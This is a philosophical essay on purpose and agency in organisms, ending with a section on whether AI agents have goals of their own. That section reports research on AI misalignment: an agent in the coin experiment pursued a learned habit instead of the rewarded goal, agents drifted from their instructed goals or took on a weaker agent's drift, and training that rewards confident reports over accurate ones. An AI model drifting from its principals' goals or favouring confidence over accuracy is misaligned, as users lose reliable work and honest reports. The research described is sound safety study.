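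Nahas and Sachs suggest that the two accounts explain different things. Organisational theories try to explain how agency is possible, while Walsh uses agency to explain, for example, why organisms behave and evolve as they do. If so, one could accept both, but the organisational view, at least in its usual form, accounts only for the goal of staying in existence, and Walsh thinks organisms have many others.

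Observing goals is also harder than the examples of the rabbit and the cat make it seem, because people readily see purposes where there are none. An observer can guard against this by blocking the rabbit's path or opening a second burrow, and checking whether the rabbit changes course accordingly.

### The squirrel's way of life

A squirrel shivers, licks its wounds, buries acorns, fights off rivals and runs up trees to escape dogs. Nahas thinks people who study such activities one at a time miss how they fit together into a way of life, the coordinated pattern in which a kind of organism develops, feeds, reproduces and dies. Following the biologist E. S. Russell, Nahas uses "goal" for what a single activity aims at and "end" for the way of life as a whole.

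When a Caribbean reef squid squirts ink, its goal is to escape a predator. Saying that it squirts ink in order to be a Caribbean reef squid would be odd, and would not explain why it used its ink instead of swimming off. An animal's way of life instead explains why it has its particular combination of features. Keen sight would be of little use to a hawk that could not fly high enough to search the ground, or that had no talons to grip what it found.

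The salmon is less of a problem for this account than for the organisational view. As it prepares to spawn, its body stores energy and diverts it to the reproductive organs, and Nahas counts its death soon after spawning as part of living as a salmon. The journey upstream can therefore have reproduction as its goal even though it leads to the salmon's death, and we need not treat the family line as the thing that maintains itself.

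Okasha objects that the parts of an organism do not always work towards the same end. Some flowering plants normally produce both pollen and egg cells, but certain genes in their mitochondria pass to offspring only through the egg cells. These genes can stop a plant from making pollen, which helps the genes spread but prevents the plant from fertilising itself. Nahas replies that an organism can be an agent without being perfectly unified. People with conflicting aims are still agents, although they may not be very effective.

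### Helmets, Bibles and screwdrivers

If organisms have goals of their own, tools can get their purposes from those goals. Two soldiers, for example, run across a field under fire. One survives because his helmet stops a bullet, and the other because a Bible he is carrying stops one. On Nahas's account, only the helmet has the function of stopping bullets, because its owner wears it to stay alive. The other soldier's wish to stay alive does not explain why he is carrying a Bible. A sheet of metal that he found on the field and used as a shield would have that function, even though nobody designed it for that.

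It follows that a thing can have different functions in different activities. A screwdriver's maker intended it for turning screws, but when someone uses it to lever open a tin of paint, opening the tin is also its function. Nahas extends this to parts of animals. A black heron flies with its wings, but it also spreads them around its head in shallow water to make shade, which attracts fish and makes them easier to see.

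This is why Nahas objects to accounts, such as Michael Ruse's, that model organisms on artefacts. We cannot say what a tool is for without saying who is using it and with what goal. The objection has less force against Rosenblueth and his colleagues. They also used machines as models, but they were interested in the torpedo's feedback, which does not depend on what anyone wants the torpedo for.

### What wolves do

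Michael Thompson, in *Life and Action* (2008), and Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), begin with statements about kinds of living thing, such as "wolves hunt in packs". These statements describe what Thompson calls a life form, rather than all or most members of the kind. Most acorns rot or get eaten, for example, yet it is true that acorns grow into oaks.

Generalisations about how a species lives also set a standard for its individual members. Since wolves hunt in packs, something is wrong with a wolf that shares the pack's food but never helps it hunt. Foot does not think every true generalisation sets a standard. Blue tits have a blue patch on their heads, but if the patch plays no part in how they live, a blue tit without one is not defective. A peacock with a dull tail is defective, because peacocks attract mates by displaying their tails.

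This standard applies in two cases that were problems for the organisational view. An acorn is supposed to become an oak because that is how oaks live, even though the acorn has no trunk or leaves to maintain. And a vet who thinks something is wrong with a two-legged goat can point out that goats walk on four legs. Nahas instead thinks the goat had found an unexpected way to live a goat's life, since its bones, muscles and tendons developed to suit walking on its hind legs as it learned to do so. The vet and Nahas could both be right, because an animal can adapt well to lacking something. But the goat is managing, so the idea that it lacks anything comes from comparing it with its life form.

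Thompson argues that we rely on life forms even when we seem only to describe what happens. Suppose an animal moves its jaws and something passes down its throat. To call this eating, we have to connect it with digestion, growth and the removal of waste, and so give it a role in the animal's life. If Thompson is right, a biologist who gave up purposes altogether could no longer describe an animal as eating.

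Thompson's argument may show only how we have to think about living things. Kant would have agreed that we cannot think of them otherwise, but denied that this tells us what they are really like. Thompson's supporters can answer that we are much more certain that animals eat than we are of any theory about purpose. That is a good answer if "eating" implies a purpose, but a critic could say that the word just refers to a familiar series of physical events.

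### Why the warbler flies south

Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of 25 August. Part of his answer was that natural selection had shaped the genetic program the bird inherited from earlier warblers. For Thompson and Foot, warblers fly south to reach a place with insects to eat, which someone could know without having heard of evolution. Foot compares a description of a life form to a still from a moving picture. It describes how a kind of animal lives at a certain time, but not how the animal came to live that way, which is a question for evolutionary biologists.

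The standard for a warbler's heart therefore comes from how warblers live, not from past selection or from that one warbler. This makes Swampman a puzzle here too. If his heart stopped, it would have failed by this standard only if he shared the human life form, and it is hard to say whether a creature with a human body but no human parents does.

Thompson and Foot treat reproduction as one part of an organism's life among others, but some evolutionary biologists consider it more important than the other parts. Alan Grafen, for example, argues that selection produces organisms whose overall goal is to spread their genes, because it favours whatever helps them do so. They may pursue this goal through their own offspring or by helping relatives, as sterile worker ants do. A warbler would then eat insects, and do everything else it does, for the sake of reproduction.

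One reply is that this confuses the reason traits spread with the aim of the animals that have them. A warbler that never breeds can still feed, fly and navigate well. And if we have to keep asking what each activity is for until we reach a final purpose, we can also ask what reproduction is for. Grafen's supporters will probably say that it isn't for anything further, but if explanations by purpose can stop there, it is not obvious why they cannot stop at getting food.

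Grafen's supporters could answer that animals sacrifice a great deal to reproduce, and that salmon even give up their lives. They could add that when selection favours caution, as in long-lived seabirds that abandon a breeding attempt in a bad year, it does so because the survivors can breed again later. This explains well why life forms are as they are. It gives Foot a reason to say that spawning matters more to salmon than survival does, but she needn't say that a warbler catches insects only in order to breed.

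### Vines, hammocks and matches

Followers of Aristotle and of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas also appeal to what kind of thing an organism is, but they trace its ends to a nature inside it. Feser, in *Aristotle's Revenge* (2019), describes a hammock that Tarzan makes from liana vines. The vines take in water and grow in a certain way because of what they are, as long as nothing prevents them. They have no tendency to become a bed, so Tarzan has to impose that end on them. In traditional terms, a vine has a substantial form, which makes it a single thing with its own nature. A hammock has only an accidental form, an arrangement of things that already have natures.

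This view differs from William Paley's, although its defenders usually believe in God. Paley traced an eye's purpose directly to a designer, whereas Feser thinks its immediate source is the animal's nature. He agrees with Aquinas that all natures ultimately depend on a divine intellect, but he thinks this needs a separate argument. An atheist can know that acorns tend to become oaks, just as they can know that copper conducts electricity.

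Feser also thinks that natural things have ends whether or not they are alive. The phosphorus in a match head, for example, is directed towards producing flame and heat. This is the simplest kind of teleology, in which a cause is directed towards its characteristic effect. The philosopher Paul Hoffman called it the core of the notion of teleology. Feser finds more complex kinds in processes with several stages, such as the water cycle, and then in plants, animals and human reasoning. Only animals and people are aware of any of their ends.

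Some philosophers with no interest in Aquinas have come to a similar view of causes. They think that things have causal powers, each of which is a power to produce a particular effect. Salt is soluble even if it stays in its packet forever, so its solubility seems directed at dissolving, which may never happen. George Molnar, in *Powers* (2003), compared this to the way a thought can be about something that does not exist. If he was right, something a little like a final cause may exist throughout the physical world.

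Salt has the power to dissolve, but salt that never dissolves has not failed at anything, and dissolving does it no good. Arsenic has the power to kill people, but nobody would infer that killing is its purpose. Modern Aristotelians disagree about whether such powers are purposive. According to Nahas, Christopher Austin holds that they all are, whereas Walsh thinks that only living things have purposes. Nahas sides with Walsh. A common worry about Austin's position is that it makes final causes hard to distinguish from efficient ones.

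Feser accepts that phosphorus has no function and no good of its own, but says that a part of an organism is different because it serves the good of the whole. A heart has the power to make a sound and the power to pump, but only pumping serves the animal. The distinction is sensible, but it means that directed powers give little support to the claim that organisms have purposes, since something else has to determine which of the heart's powers is its end. For Feser, this is the animal's nature.

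### Natures that evolve

Mayr thought Darwin had made the idea of such natures obsolete. On his account, biologists once treated each species as an unchanging type and the differences between its members as unimportant. Darwin showed that species change and that selection works on these differences. Many philosophers add that there is no single way to decide where one species ends and another begins.

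Modern Aristotelians reply that Mayr was attacking a theory of classification, whereas Aristotle wanted to explain how an individual grows and lives. Walsh and Austin identify an organism's nature with its capacities for development. Austin thinks networks of genes that regulate one another probably underlie these capacities. They keep an embryo on course when conditions vary, and let it develop differently when it has to, as the goat did. Natures in this sense do not need sharp boundaries. Michael Devitt points out that when one species gradually evolves into another, many organisms along the way will not clearly belong to either.

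This account answers Mayr, but it also has to provide a standard of success. As with Mayr's genetic program, the same capacities can build either a sound heart or one with a hole. Walsh and Austin could say that a sound heart is the end because development reaches it despite various disturbances, and that a hole appears when a disturbance is too great. This seems plausible for hearts.

Foot's standard is harder to apply to the Mexican cavefish. Members of the species that live in surface rivers can see, while those in dark caves are blind. The first blind fish in the caves belonged to a life form that used its eyes, so by that standard they were presumably defective, although their blindness may have done them no harm. If we say they were not defective because they could live well without sight, we are judging them by what they needed in the cave rather than by their life form.

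Foot could reply that the standard applies to a kind of animal in its natural habitat. On this view, a lame deer is still defective in a zoo that feeds it, and a blind fish is still defective in a cave. That seems right for the deer. But after a hundred generations in the dark, the cave is the fish's natural habitat, and Foot would have to say that at some point blindness stopped being a defect. She can accept that there was no exact moment when it did. Even so, a fish could then stop being defective because of how its relatives had come to live, with no change in the fish itself.

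Nahas's version has the opposite problem. Nobody could list in advance all the ways of life possible for goats, since each animal works out its own as it develops. So it is hard to see how a goat could fail to live as a goat, short of dying. It can still fail to achieve its goals, for example if it tries to reach some leaves and cannot.

### Does a honeysuckle have a goal?

It is more doubtful whether plants have goals. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman ask whether agency in organisms without a nervous system is real or just a useful fiction. Foot accepts that plants grow upwards in order to get to the light, but she thinks it is "fanciful" to say that her honeysuckle is trying to do so, or that the light is its end. On her view, the purpose belongs to the growing rather than to the plant. She says much the same about migrating birds.

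Walsh can go further, because he requires only that an agent adjust what it does to what its surroundings allow. Many plants do this. When neighbours shade them, they put more of their growth into a tall stem, which may lift their leaves back into the light.

A sceptic could still say that a plant merely has a typical history. Stars like the Sun swell into red giants and end as white dwarfs, and "stars like the Sun become red giants" closely resembles a statement about a life form. But if a collision destroyed such a star before it swelled, nobody would call it defective. Thompson says that his statements describe how the phases of a life depend on one another, but the phases of a star also depend on one another, since the helium it fuses late in its history is helium it made earlier from hydrogen.

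To show that the honeysuckle differs from a star, we have to describe what the phases of its life do, as well as how honeysuckles usually live. A star keeps shining roughly as a flame keeps burning, by using up its fuel. A honeysuckle builds roots and leaves that supply each other, and it grows in a new direction if something blocks its light. These are good reasons to think that it has more than a typical history, but they come from the organisational and feedback views.

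The death of the salmon, which Nahas includes in its way of life, raises the same problem. If everything typical of salmon belonged to their end, dying would be part of the purpose of a salmon's life, and Aristotle laughed at a poet for saying something similar about a man. More plausibly, the salmon swims upstream to spawn and dies as a result. But to say this, we have to distinguish what is good for salmon, or for their offspring, from what merely happens to them, and both are equally typical of how salmon live.

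## Whether purposes explain anything that physical causes leave out

A physiologist could in principle explain every stroke of a salmon's tail by the nerve signals and muscle contractions that produce it. If the explanation is complete, it is unclear what we add by saying that the salmon swims upstream in order to spawn. Sceptics conclude that we add nothing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every event in a living body has physical causes that are enough to bring it about. Vitalists such as Hans Driesch denied this.
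2. We can describe all these causes without mentioning goals. People who think that a goal is itself a physical state, like the setting of a thermostat, say that a complete description would include the goal under another name.
3. Once we know causes that are enough to bring an event about, nothing about it remains to explain. Denis Walsh denies this.
4. Therefore, goals explain nothing that happens in a living body.

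Some physical events may be partly random, but then physical causes settle the chances, which leaves goals no more to do than before.

The argument that physical causes make goals redundant seems to prove too much. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball observes that similar reasoning would make photosynthesis redundant, since one could instead describe how certain molecules absorb light and pass on electrons. Yet photosynthesis does explain why leaves give off oxygen. The sceptic can answer that photosynthesis is those molecular events, so the two explanations don't compete. But to defend goals in the same way, one has to say which physical states or processes they are.

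### Driesch's sea urchins

In 1888 the embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. This suggested that an egg is like a machine that shares out its parts as it divides. In 1891 Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos until the cells separated, and found that a single cell could grow into a complete but smaller larva. He later got complete larvae from single cells of four-cell embryos, and one giant larva by fusing two embryos.

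Driesch argued that an embryo could not be a machine, because half of an early embryo can develop into a smaller whole organism, while half a machine is not a smaller machine of the same kind. He concluded that something non-physical directs development, and named it "entelechy", a word he took from Aristotle. In his account, entelechy has no location and supplies no energy, but holds back some of the chemical processes that could occur in the embryo and lets others proceed.

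A physical system doesn't need a fixed job for each of its parts. A sea urchin egg's first two divisions run from top to bottom, so each of the first four cells inherits material from both ends. What their descendants become then depends partly on signals between them. For example, cells that release a protein called Nodal prompt their neighbours to release it too. They also release an inhibitor, Lefty, which spreads further and stops distant cells from releasing Nodal. This leaves a single patch of Nodal, which marks the side where the mouth will form. This process can work in an embryo half the normal size, so the small larva still gets one mouth in the right place.

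In the 1930s Sven Hörstadius cut sea urchin embryos in half crosswise. The upper half, which lacked material from the bottom of the egg, typically became a hollow ball without a gut. When he attached four tiny cells from the bottom of another embryo to an upper half, it developed a gut and became a nearly normal larva.

Someone who explains development by goals would say that it is directed towards a whole larva, and that Driesch's separated cells reached that end by an unusual route. The same explanation covers the fused embryos, which started with twice the usual material rather than half. It also gives a reason to call the gutless ball a failure. But we could not use it to predict that the upper half will fail, or that four cells from the bottom will rescue it. One could say that the upper half has the right goal and lacks the means, but only someone who knew about the signals could have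 said so in advance.

### Walsh's answer

Walsh thinks some events must be "explained twice over" to be fully understood, once by their mechanisms and once by their purposes. He doesn't offer goals as a rival to cell signals. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* sets out how explanation by purposes is supposed to work.

A cause explains an effect partly because the effect would have been different if the cause had been. On Walsh's account, a goal explains an action in a parallel way. If a cheetah turns left in order to catch a gazelle, then, other things being equal:

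- If catching the gazelle had required a right turn, the cheetah would have turned right.
- If the cheetah had had a different goal, it would have done what that goal required.

We can test the first claim by changing the circumstances while keeping the goal the same, and the second by changing the goal in the same circumstances. Neither claim involves backward causation, because the goal isn't a cause of the turn. The goal is related to the turn as cutting is related to iron in Aristotle's example of the saw, since a saw has to be made of something hard if it is to cut wood.

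Fulda distinguishes mechanisms, which produce their effects, from goals, which require their means. Suppose the gazelle goes left and the cheetah slips and goes right. The slip has physical causes, just as a successful turn would, but it is the wrong movement for the hunt. The redundancy argument is about why events happen, so even if it is sound, it does not show that physical causes can also explain why the slip was a mistake. A defender of purposes still has to explain what makes catching the gazelle the cheetah's goal.

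However, Walsh's answer has a weakness as an account of why the cheetah turned. A complete physical model of the cheetah's eyes, brain and muscles could also be used to predict what it would have done if the gazelle had gone right, so goals don't seem to add any information about what the cheetah would do.

Purposes may help us see what very different organisms have in common. An amoeba hunts single-celled paramecia by following chemical traces and engulfing its prey. It has no legs, eyes or brain, yet if the paramecium had gone another way, the amoeba would have followed. A physical model of this hunt would look very different from a model of a hunt by an animal with legs, eyes and a brain, and we couldn't tell from either model alone that both are hunts.

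Bourrat and Barron argue that Walsh shows only that explanations by goals are compatible with physical ones, not that physics could never in principle replace them. They distrust the stronger claim because they think it usually assumes something that physics rules out. But Walsh may not need it, because if the resemblance between the two hunts is real, knowing the causes of each movement still leaves something unexplained.

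### Explanation or only a pattern?

A critic can reply that Walsh has described a pattern in what animals do without explaining it. One way to test this objection is to compare goal-based explanations with equilibrium explanations, which scientists already accept.

In 1930 the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher explained why about half of the offspring in many species are male. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, the average male will have more offspring than the average female, and parents who tend to produce sons will have more grandchildren. The tendency will spread until males are no longer scarce. The same happens with daughters if females are scarce. In 1983 the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that Fisher explained the present ratio without identifying the earlier ratio or the births that brought it to a half. A list of all the births would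 be more detailed, but it would not show that the population would have reached the same ratio from a different starting point.

Explaining the cheetah's route by its goal is similar, because we learn from it that the cheetah would have headed for the gazelle from many other positions. But in Fisher's explanation, inheritance and the number of grandchildren, not the equal ratio, change the population in each generation, and "equilibrium" is a name for where they lead. A critic can say that the cheetah's senses and muscles likewise produce all of its movement, and that "goal" is a name for where they lead. We can also explain by equilibrium why a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl, and that gives us no reason to think the ball has a purpose.

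Fisher could also work out the sex ratio from facts about parents and grandchildren, without observing it first. If we could discover an animal's goal only by seeing where it ended up, we would learn nothing new from the claim that it went there because that was its goal. But we can infer the cheetah's goal from earlier hunts and use it to predict how the cheetah will respond when a gazelle does something unexpected.

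The generalisation that a cheetah's movements fit its goal does more than describe what we have already seen, but a generalisation can make correct predictions without explaining much. Someone who has seen many white swans may correctly predict the colour of the next one without knowing why swans are white. To explain the cheetah's behaviour, we also want to know why its movements keep fitting its goal.

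Fulda tries to meet this demand by combining two theories. Walsh's account would identify agents by a pattern of behaviour that physically different systems can share, and closure of constraints would explain how organisms produce this pattern. The combination seems stronger than Walsh's account alone, but physical organisation still provides much of the explanation.

### Can a whole produce its own parts?

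Closure of constraints is supposed to make sense of Kant's idea that an organism is both cause and effect of itself. Thomas Teufel objects that an oak whose parts keep changing must be either a series of different oaks, each affecting the next, or a single thing that is an effect of its own effects. The first option, in his words, "walks and quacks like good old mechanism". He counts the second as a form of backward causation, even though nothing has to travel back in time. He thinks no scientifically acceptable account of wholes avoids this choice.

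The best reply is that the oak consists of relations between parts that last for different lengths of time. A branch holds leaves up to the light for many years. Each leaf lasts a single summer, and the sugar it makes helps add new wood to the branch. So the branch does not have to exist before itself, and no leaf helps cause its own growth. The oak remains the same oak because this arrangement persists, even though the leaves change every year. Cuciniello accepts that this makes the oak a cause of itself, but only in the sense that its parts continually sustain one another.

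The reply seems to show that self-production is possible, but it does so by tracing every influence to ordinary physical effects of one part on another. It therefore gives no reason to think that the whole oak causes anything that its parts, arranged as they are, do not. Someone who wants purposes to explain more than this still needs an argument like Walsh's.

### Is the whole organism ever in control?

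James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, in *Biological agency* (2025), argue that biologists who look for control by a whole organism always find a particular part or process instead. For example, a small cluster of neurons in the brain largely controls a mammal's daily rhythm of sleeping and waking, even though the rhythm seems to involve the whole animal. Experimenters test whether one thing causes another by varying the first and watching the second. They can vary an animal's temperature or block one of its proteins, but they cannot vary the whole animal while leaving all its parts alone. So no experiment could show that the whole is responsible rather than the parts.

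DiFrisco and Gawne allow that some explanations do not run upwards from molecules. The voltage across a neuron's membrane opens and closes protein channels, which in turn change the voltage. This voltage is a feature of the whole cell, but experimenters can measure and alter it like any other cause, and they learn nothing more by calling the cell an agent.

DiFrisco and Gawne argue that the same behaviour fits too many goals. If reaching an end state from different starting points and despite disturbances were enough for a goal, dying would be a goal of all animals, and staying close to the ground would be a goal of most. They recognise only two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other is the pursuit of goals that an animal represents in its mind, which only some animals with complex nervous systems can do. They see nothing else shared by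 yeast, ferns and mammals that biologists need agency to explain.

DiFrisco and Gawne ask what a biologist would gain by saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing. This would not help her predict when a wound will fail to heal or how a tumour might develop, but studying the signals between cells might. They conclude that agency is "a concept without a research program". DiFrisco also told Quanta Magazine that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of life risks implying a hidden self-awareness.

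The argument about experiments works well against anyone who thinks the whole organism is a cause in addition to its parts. It is weaker against Walsh, who does not treat goals as causes at all, and against the organisational theorists, who use "the whole" to mean the way the parts depend on one another. The complaint about research is more serious for them because it doesn't depend on any view about wholes. It is also what one would expect from the sea urchin experiments.

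Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell are more sympathetic to agency, but they make a related objection. In *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022), they argue that the parts of the brain involved in a decision keep adjusting one another until they settle together into a new state, and that we would misunderstand this process if we treated each part as doing a separate job. But Cuciniello reports that Potter and Mitchell have also argued that this kind of interdependence is not enough to give a developing embryo "executive control" over itself, or to make any process purposive.

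Naidoo (2023), in *What does it mean to be an agent?*, draws on Walsh to describe systems in which changing one part alters how all the others work, so that we cannot say how much each contributed to the result. Winds, clouds and ocean currents affect one another in much this way, but a storm has no purpose, so this kind of interdependence does not by itself show that a system has one.

### What agency theorists reply

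Ball thinks that DiFrisco and Gawne make a category mistake by treating agency as a rival to explanation by mechanisms and natural selection. He thinks mechanisms and selection produce agency. Selection gave foxes their eyes, but we need optics and neuroscience to learn how they see. In the same way, selection explains why hares run from foxes, but not why a particular hare turned when it did.

DiFrisco and Gawne can answer that they never relied on selection alone, and that the hare's nervous system explains the turn. Ball would agree, since he says that agency "has mechanisms". They still disagree about whether any general truths about pursuing goals hold across different mechanisms. A hungry fox may ignore a hare because it has cubs to look after or because the chase looks hopeless. Ball hopes for a theory, not yet developed, of how organisms weigh such things against one another. If it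 also applied to creatures without brains, it would be the kind of result that DiFrisco and Gawne say is missing.

Ball does accept their point that goals need some detectable basis besides the outcome. For the fox, he suggests the brain circuits that govern its decisions. This answers the charge of circularity, at least for foxes, but it makes the goal part of the physical explanation rather than something that explanation leaves out.

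Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, proposes to measure agency by how well a system resolves the conflicts that often arise among its parts. Resolving them can require a kind of delayed gratification, in which the system gives up a short-term gain. By this measure, a whole can have more agency than its parts combined. This would give biologists something to test, but they would still need to show that the measure helps them make discoveries.

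### What would count as evidence

A fair test of whether purposes explain anything extra is whether a model that refers to goals leads to a successful prediction or intervention that the mechanistic models of the time did not supply. The model would have to name the goal beforehand, because otherwise someone could choose a goal to fit any result. It would be unfair to require an event that no physical account could ever explain, since most people who now defend purposes in biology do not believe such events exist.

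In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did roughly this kind of experiment on rats. They trained the rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then gave them pellets without the lever, followed by an injection that made them ill. When the rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less than rats that had experienced the pellets and the illness at separate times, even though pressing now produced no pellets for either group.

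If the lever had simply triggered a habit strengthened by past rewards, the illness should have made no difference, because it had never followed a press. The result makes sense if the rats had been pressing to get pellets and no longer wanted them, which fits Walsh's claim about what happens when the goal changes but the circumstances do not. In later work, rats with much more training kept pressing after the pellets had made them ill. An experiment can therefore distinguish between two rats that make the same movements when only one is pursuing a goal, which is a good answer to the complaint that behaviour fits too many goals.

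DiFrisco and Gawne could accept all this, since rats have brains that may represent what they want. Embryos and tissues are harder cases. An experimenter would have to change the supposed goal without changing the body's present shape, then injure the body and see what it rebuilds. Michael Levin makes this kind of claim when he says that voltage patterns in flatworms store what to build after an injury. A critic will say that a voltage pattern is just another physical cause. People who think goals are physical states will agree, but they would still have to show that treating the pattern as a goal leads experimenters to repairs or new shapes that they would not have found by treating it only as a voltage.

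## Whether machines and AI systems can have purposes of their own

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, argues against Rosenblueth and his colleagues, who thought that if a mechanical dog behaves like a living one, we must credit both with the same kind of purpose. Very different workings can produce the same behaviour, so Nicholson thinks we have to look at how a system is organised. Nicholson's example is a mechanical duck built in the eighteenth century by the French engineer Jacques de Vaucanson. The duck ate grain and later produced droppings, and physiologists took it seriously in their debates about digestion. A close examination after Vaucanson's death showed that the droppings didn't come from the grain but had been put in the tail before each performance.

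Nicholson argues that organisms have intrinsic purposes and machines have only extrinsic ones. A machine works towards an end that benefits its maker or user, whereas an organism acts on its own behalf to maintain its organisation. He borrows a comparison from Peter McLaughlin. The pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner to work, which benefits the person in the room. An elephant's heart helps the elephant to live, and the elephant itself is the final beneficiary. Nicholson concludes that an air conditioner as a whole has a function and an elephant does not, because an elephant isn't for anything.

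He adds that a thermostat or a torpedo still exists after someone switches it off, but nobody can switch off an organism without destroying its structure. This is a little too strong, because clinics keep human embryos frozen for years with almost no chemical activity, and some develop normally after thawing. But a thawed embryo has to start rebuilding itself or it will die, whereas a thermostat doesn't have to rebuild itself to continue existing.

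### Living things made for a use

If Nicholson is right, whether a thing has purposes of its own depends on how it works, not on who made it. We can test this on living things that people have made or changed for their own ends.

Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd sheep. Nicholson says that breeders "hijack" what animals already do, giving them extra functions. A sheepdog is for herding much as a knife is for cutting, but it also eats and sleeps for its own sake. The two kinds of purpose can conflict. Breeders have produced chickens that put on meat so quickly that many have trouble walking, which may suit a farmer but is bad for the chickens. If a chicken had only the farmer's purposes, it would be hard to say what is bad about this.

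Synthetic cells are a step closer to machines. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute chemically copied a bacterium's genome and put the copy into a cell whose own genome they had removed. Nicholson does not count this as making an organism, since the rest of the cell came from a living one. But he accepts that if biologists built a self-maintaining cell from scratch, it would act on its own behalf and by its own norms. That seems right, because even a cell built to produce a malaria drug for patients would still take in sugar to maintain itself.

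Robots made of frog cells are harder to classify. In 2020 a team that included Michael Levin and the roboticist Josh Bongard used a computer program to test many body shapes in simulation and keep those that moved best. They then shaped clumps of skin and heart-muscle cells from frog embryos to match, and the beating heart cells pushed the clumps across a dish. The robots lived for about a week on food stored in their cells. When an experimenter cut one nearly in half, it closed up again. The team's purpose was for the robots to move across the dish. The program had not selected the shapes for their ability to heal, yet healing held the robot together. It is less clear whether healing served the robot as a whole, which could not feed itself, or was just what skin cells do.

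So a thing that people made for a use can also have ends of its own, and building AI systems to serve us doesn't by itself make any purposes they have ours. But the dogs, the cells and the robots all consist of living material that was already maintaining itself, so they give us no reason to think that AI systems do have purposes of their own.

### A research agent

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers adjust by training. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to software that runs the commands the model writes, adds the results to a running record, and has the model continue from that record.

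Suppose a salmon farmer asks such an agent to survey the research on treatments for sea lice. When one database is offline, the agent uses another. When it finds hardly any studies of a treatment, it searches for the names that researchers in other countries use for it. By evening it has produced a report.

If purpose is only a way of describing things, all that matters is whether we can predict the agent well by assuming it wants a complete survey. We can, and nobody could work out from the weights alone that it would try a second database. Levin and Resnik include computer programs and robots among possible agents. They say "goal" is a useful word when an engineer can leave some of the steps to the system, as the farmer does here, instead of managing each one.

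Kant would presumably have classed the AI agent with the watch, since its makers had an idea of the whole before they built it. The comparison is inexact because nobody chose the agent's individual weights the way a watchmaker chooses each wheel for a known purpose.

### Training as selection

On the selected-effects theory, whether the agent has a purpose depends on how it came to behave as it does. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a person or a program scores the attempts. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps that led to high scores more likely. This process does not fit Neander's version of the theory, which requires ancestors and genes. It fits Garson's broader version better, because he allows that learning by trial and error can give an infant's cry a function.

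Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, objects that theories based on selection suit artificial systems only imperfectly, because people engineer the selection. It is not obvious why this should matter, since people also engineered the selection of sheepdogs, and sheepdogs circle the flock partly because people bred earlier dogs that did so.

If training counts as selection, the agent's habit of checking one study against another may have a function, as long as training strengthened the habit because it led to better scores. The goal of surveying lice treatments is new, since no one trained the agent on this farmer's request, but Millikan can explain it the way she explains antibodies against new viruses. If the agent's tendency to follow instructions has the function of bringing about whatever an instruction describes, each new instruction gives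 the agent a new goal.

These functions may not be what the developers wanted. If the people who score reports prefer confident ones to accurate ones, training will favour sounding confident. The system may also now pursue something other than what training favoured. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. One could say that its behaviour was for getting the coin, because the coin earned the reward, or that training had favoured running to the end, because the agent had learned to do that. The training history fits both descriptions, since the coin had always been at the end. Moving the coin showed where the agent was heading, just as moving a lamp shows where plankton are heading.

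On this view, the agent can have purposes that its developers did not intend and that do not depend on what anyone now thinks of it. But these purposes depend on past scores, and the theory does not require them to be good for the agent.

### How well agents keep to their goals

On the feedback view, the agent has a goal if it returns to its task after disturbances and can complete it in different ways. The second database is some evidence of this. Stronger evidence requires experiments, which AI safety researchers have begun to run.

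Arike and colleagues, in *Technical Report* (2025), studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its original instructions. They gave agents a goal, then either placed competing goals in their environment or had them first pursue a different goal as a means to the main one. They compared the agents' behavior with a neutral baseline over records of more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a novel. The best agent, which used the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for that long in the hardest setting. But every agent drifted to some extent, and more so when the task required it to adapt over a long period under pressure.

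Newer models do better on a similar test, described in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), in which agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. They mostly kept to this goal even when the experimenters pressed them to abandon it. But when the same models had to continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many of them adopted its drift. A model's ability to rank some instructions above others was a poor predictor of whether it would resist the drift.

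The second result is hard to reconcile with the view that the agent works like a thermostat. A thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room, whoever let the room get cold. An agent that corrected errors in this way would see from the record that the fund had stopped pursuing profit, and change course. Arike and colleagues found signs that agents deep into a long record increasingly repeat the patterns already in it. Heavily trained rats likewise keep pressing a lever for pellets they no longer want. An agent may therefore pursue a goal at one point in a task and continue a habit at another, and we cannot tell which it is doing just by watching it perform well.

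The experiment also bears on the view that goal-directedness comes from outside. Each model's weights were the same with or without the weaker agent's record, but starting from the record changed what the model worked toward. A field theorist could compare the record to the gradient around a bacterium, since it contains the farmer's instruction and can influence every step. But the record does not physically surround the model, so the theory would have to be extended somewhat to cover this case. The record is also not the whole explanation, because some models resist pressure that misleads others. The effect of an outside influence depends partly on the system it acts on, as with the moth and the cockroach near a lamp.

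It is also unclear what the goal belongs to, a question we do not have to ask about a salmon. If the farmer switched to a different model at midday and gave it the morning's record, the new model could finish the survey. The goal seems to belong to the model and record together, or perhaps to the model, record and software as a whole.

### Can anyone measure it?

Experiments on drift start from a goal that somebody wrote down. Researchers would also like to detect goals that nobody gave an agent, but Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no objective measure could do this.

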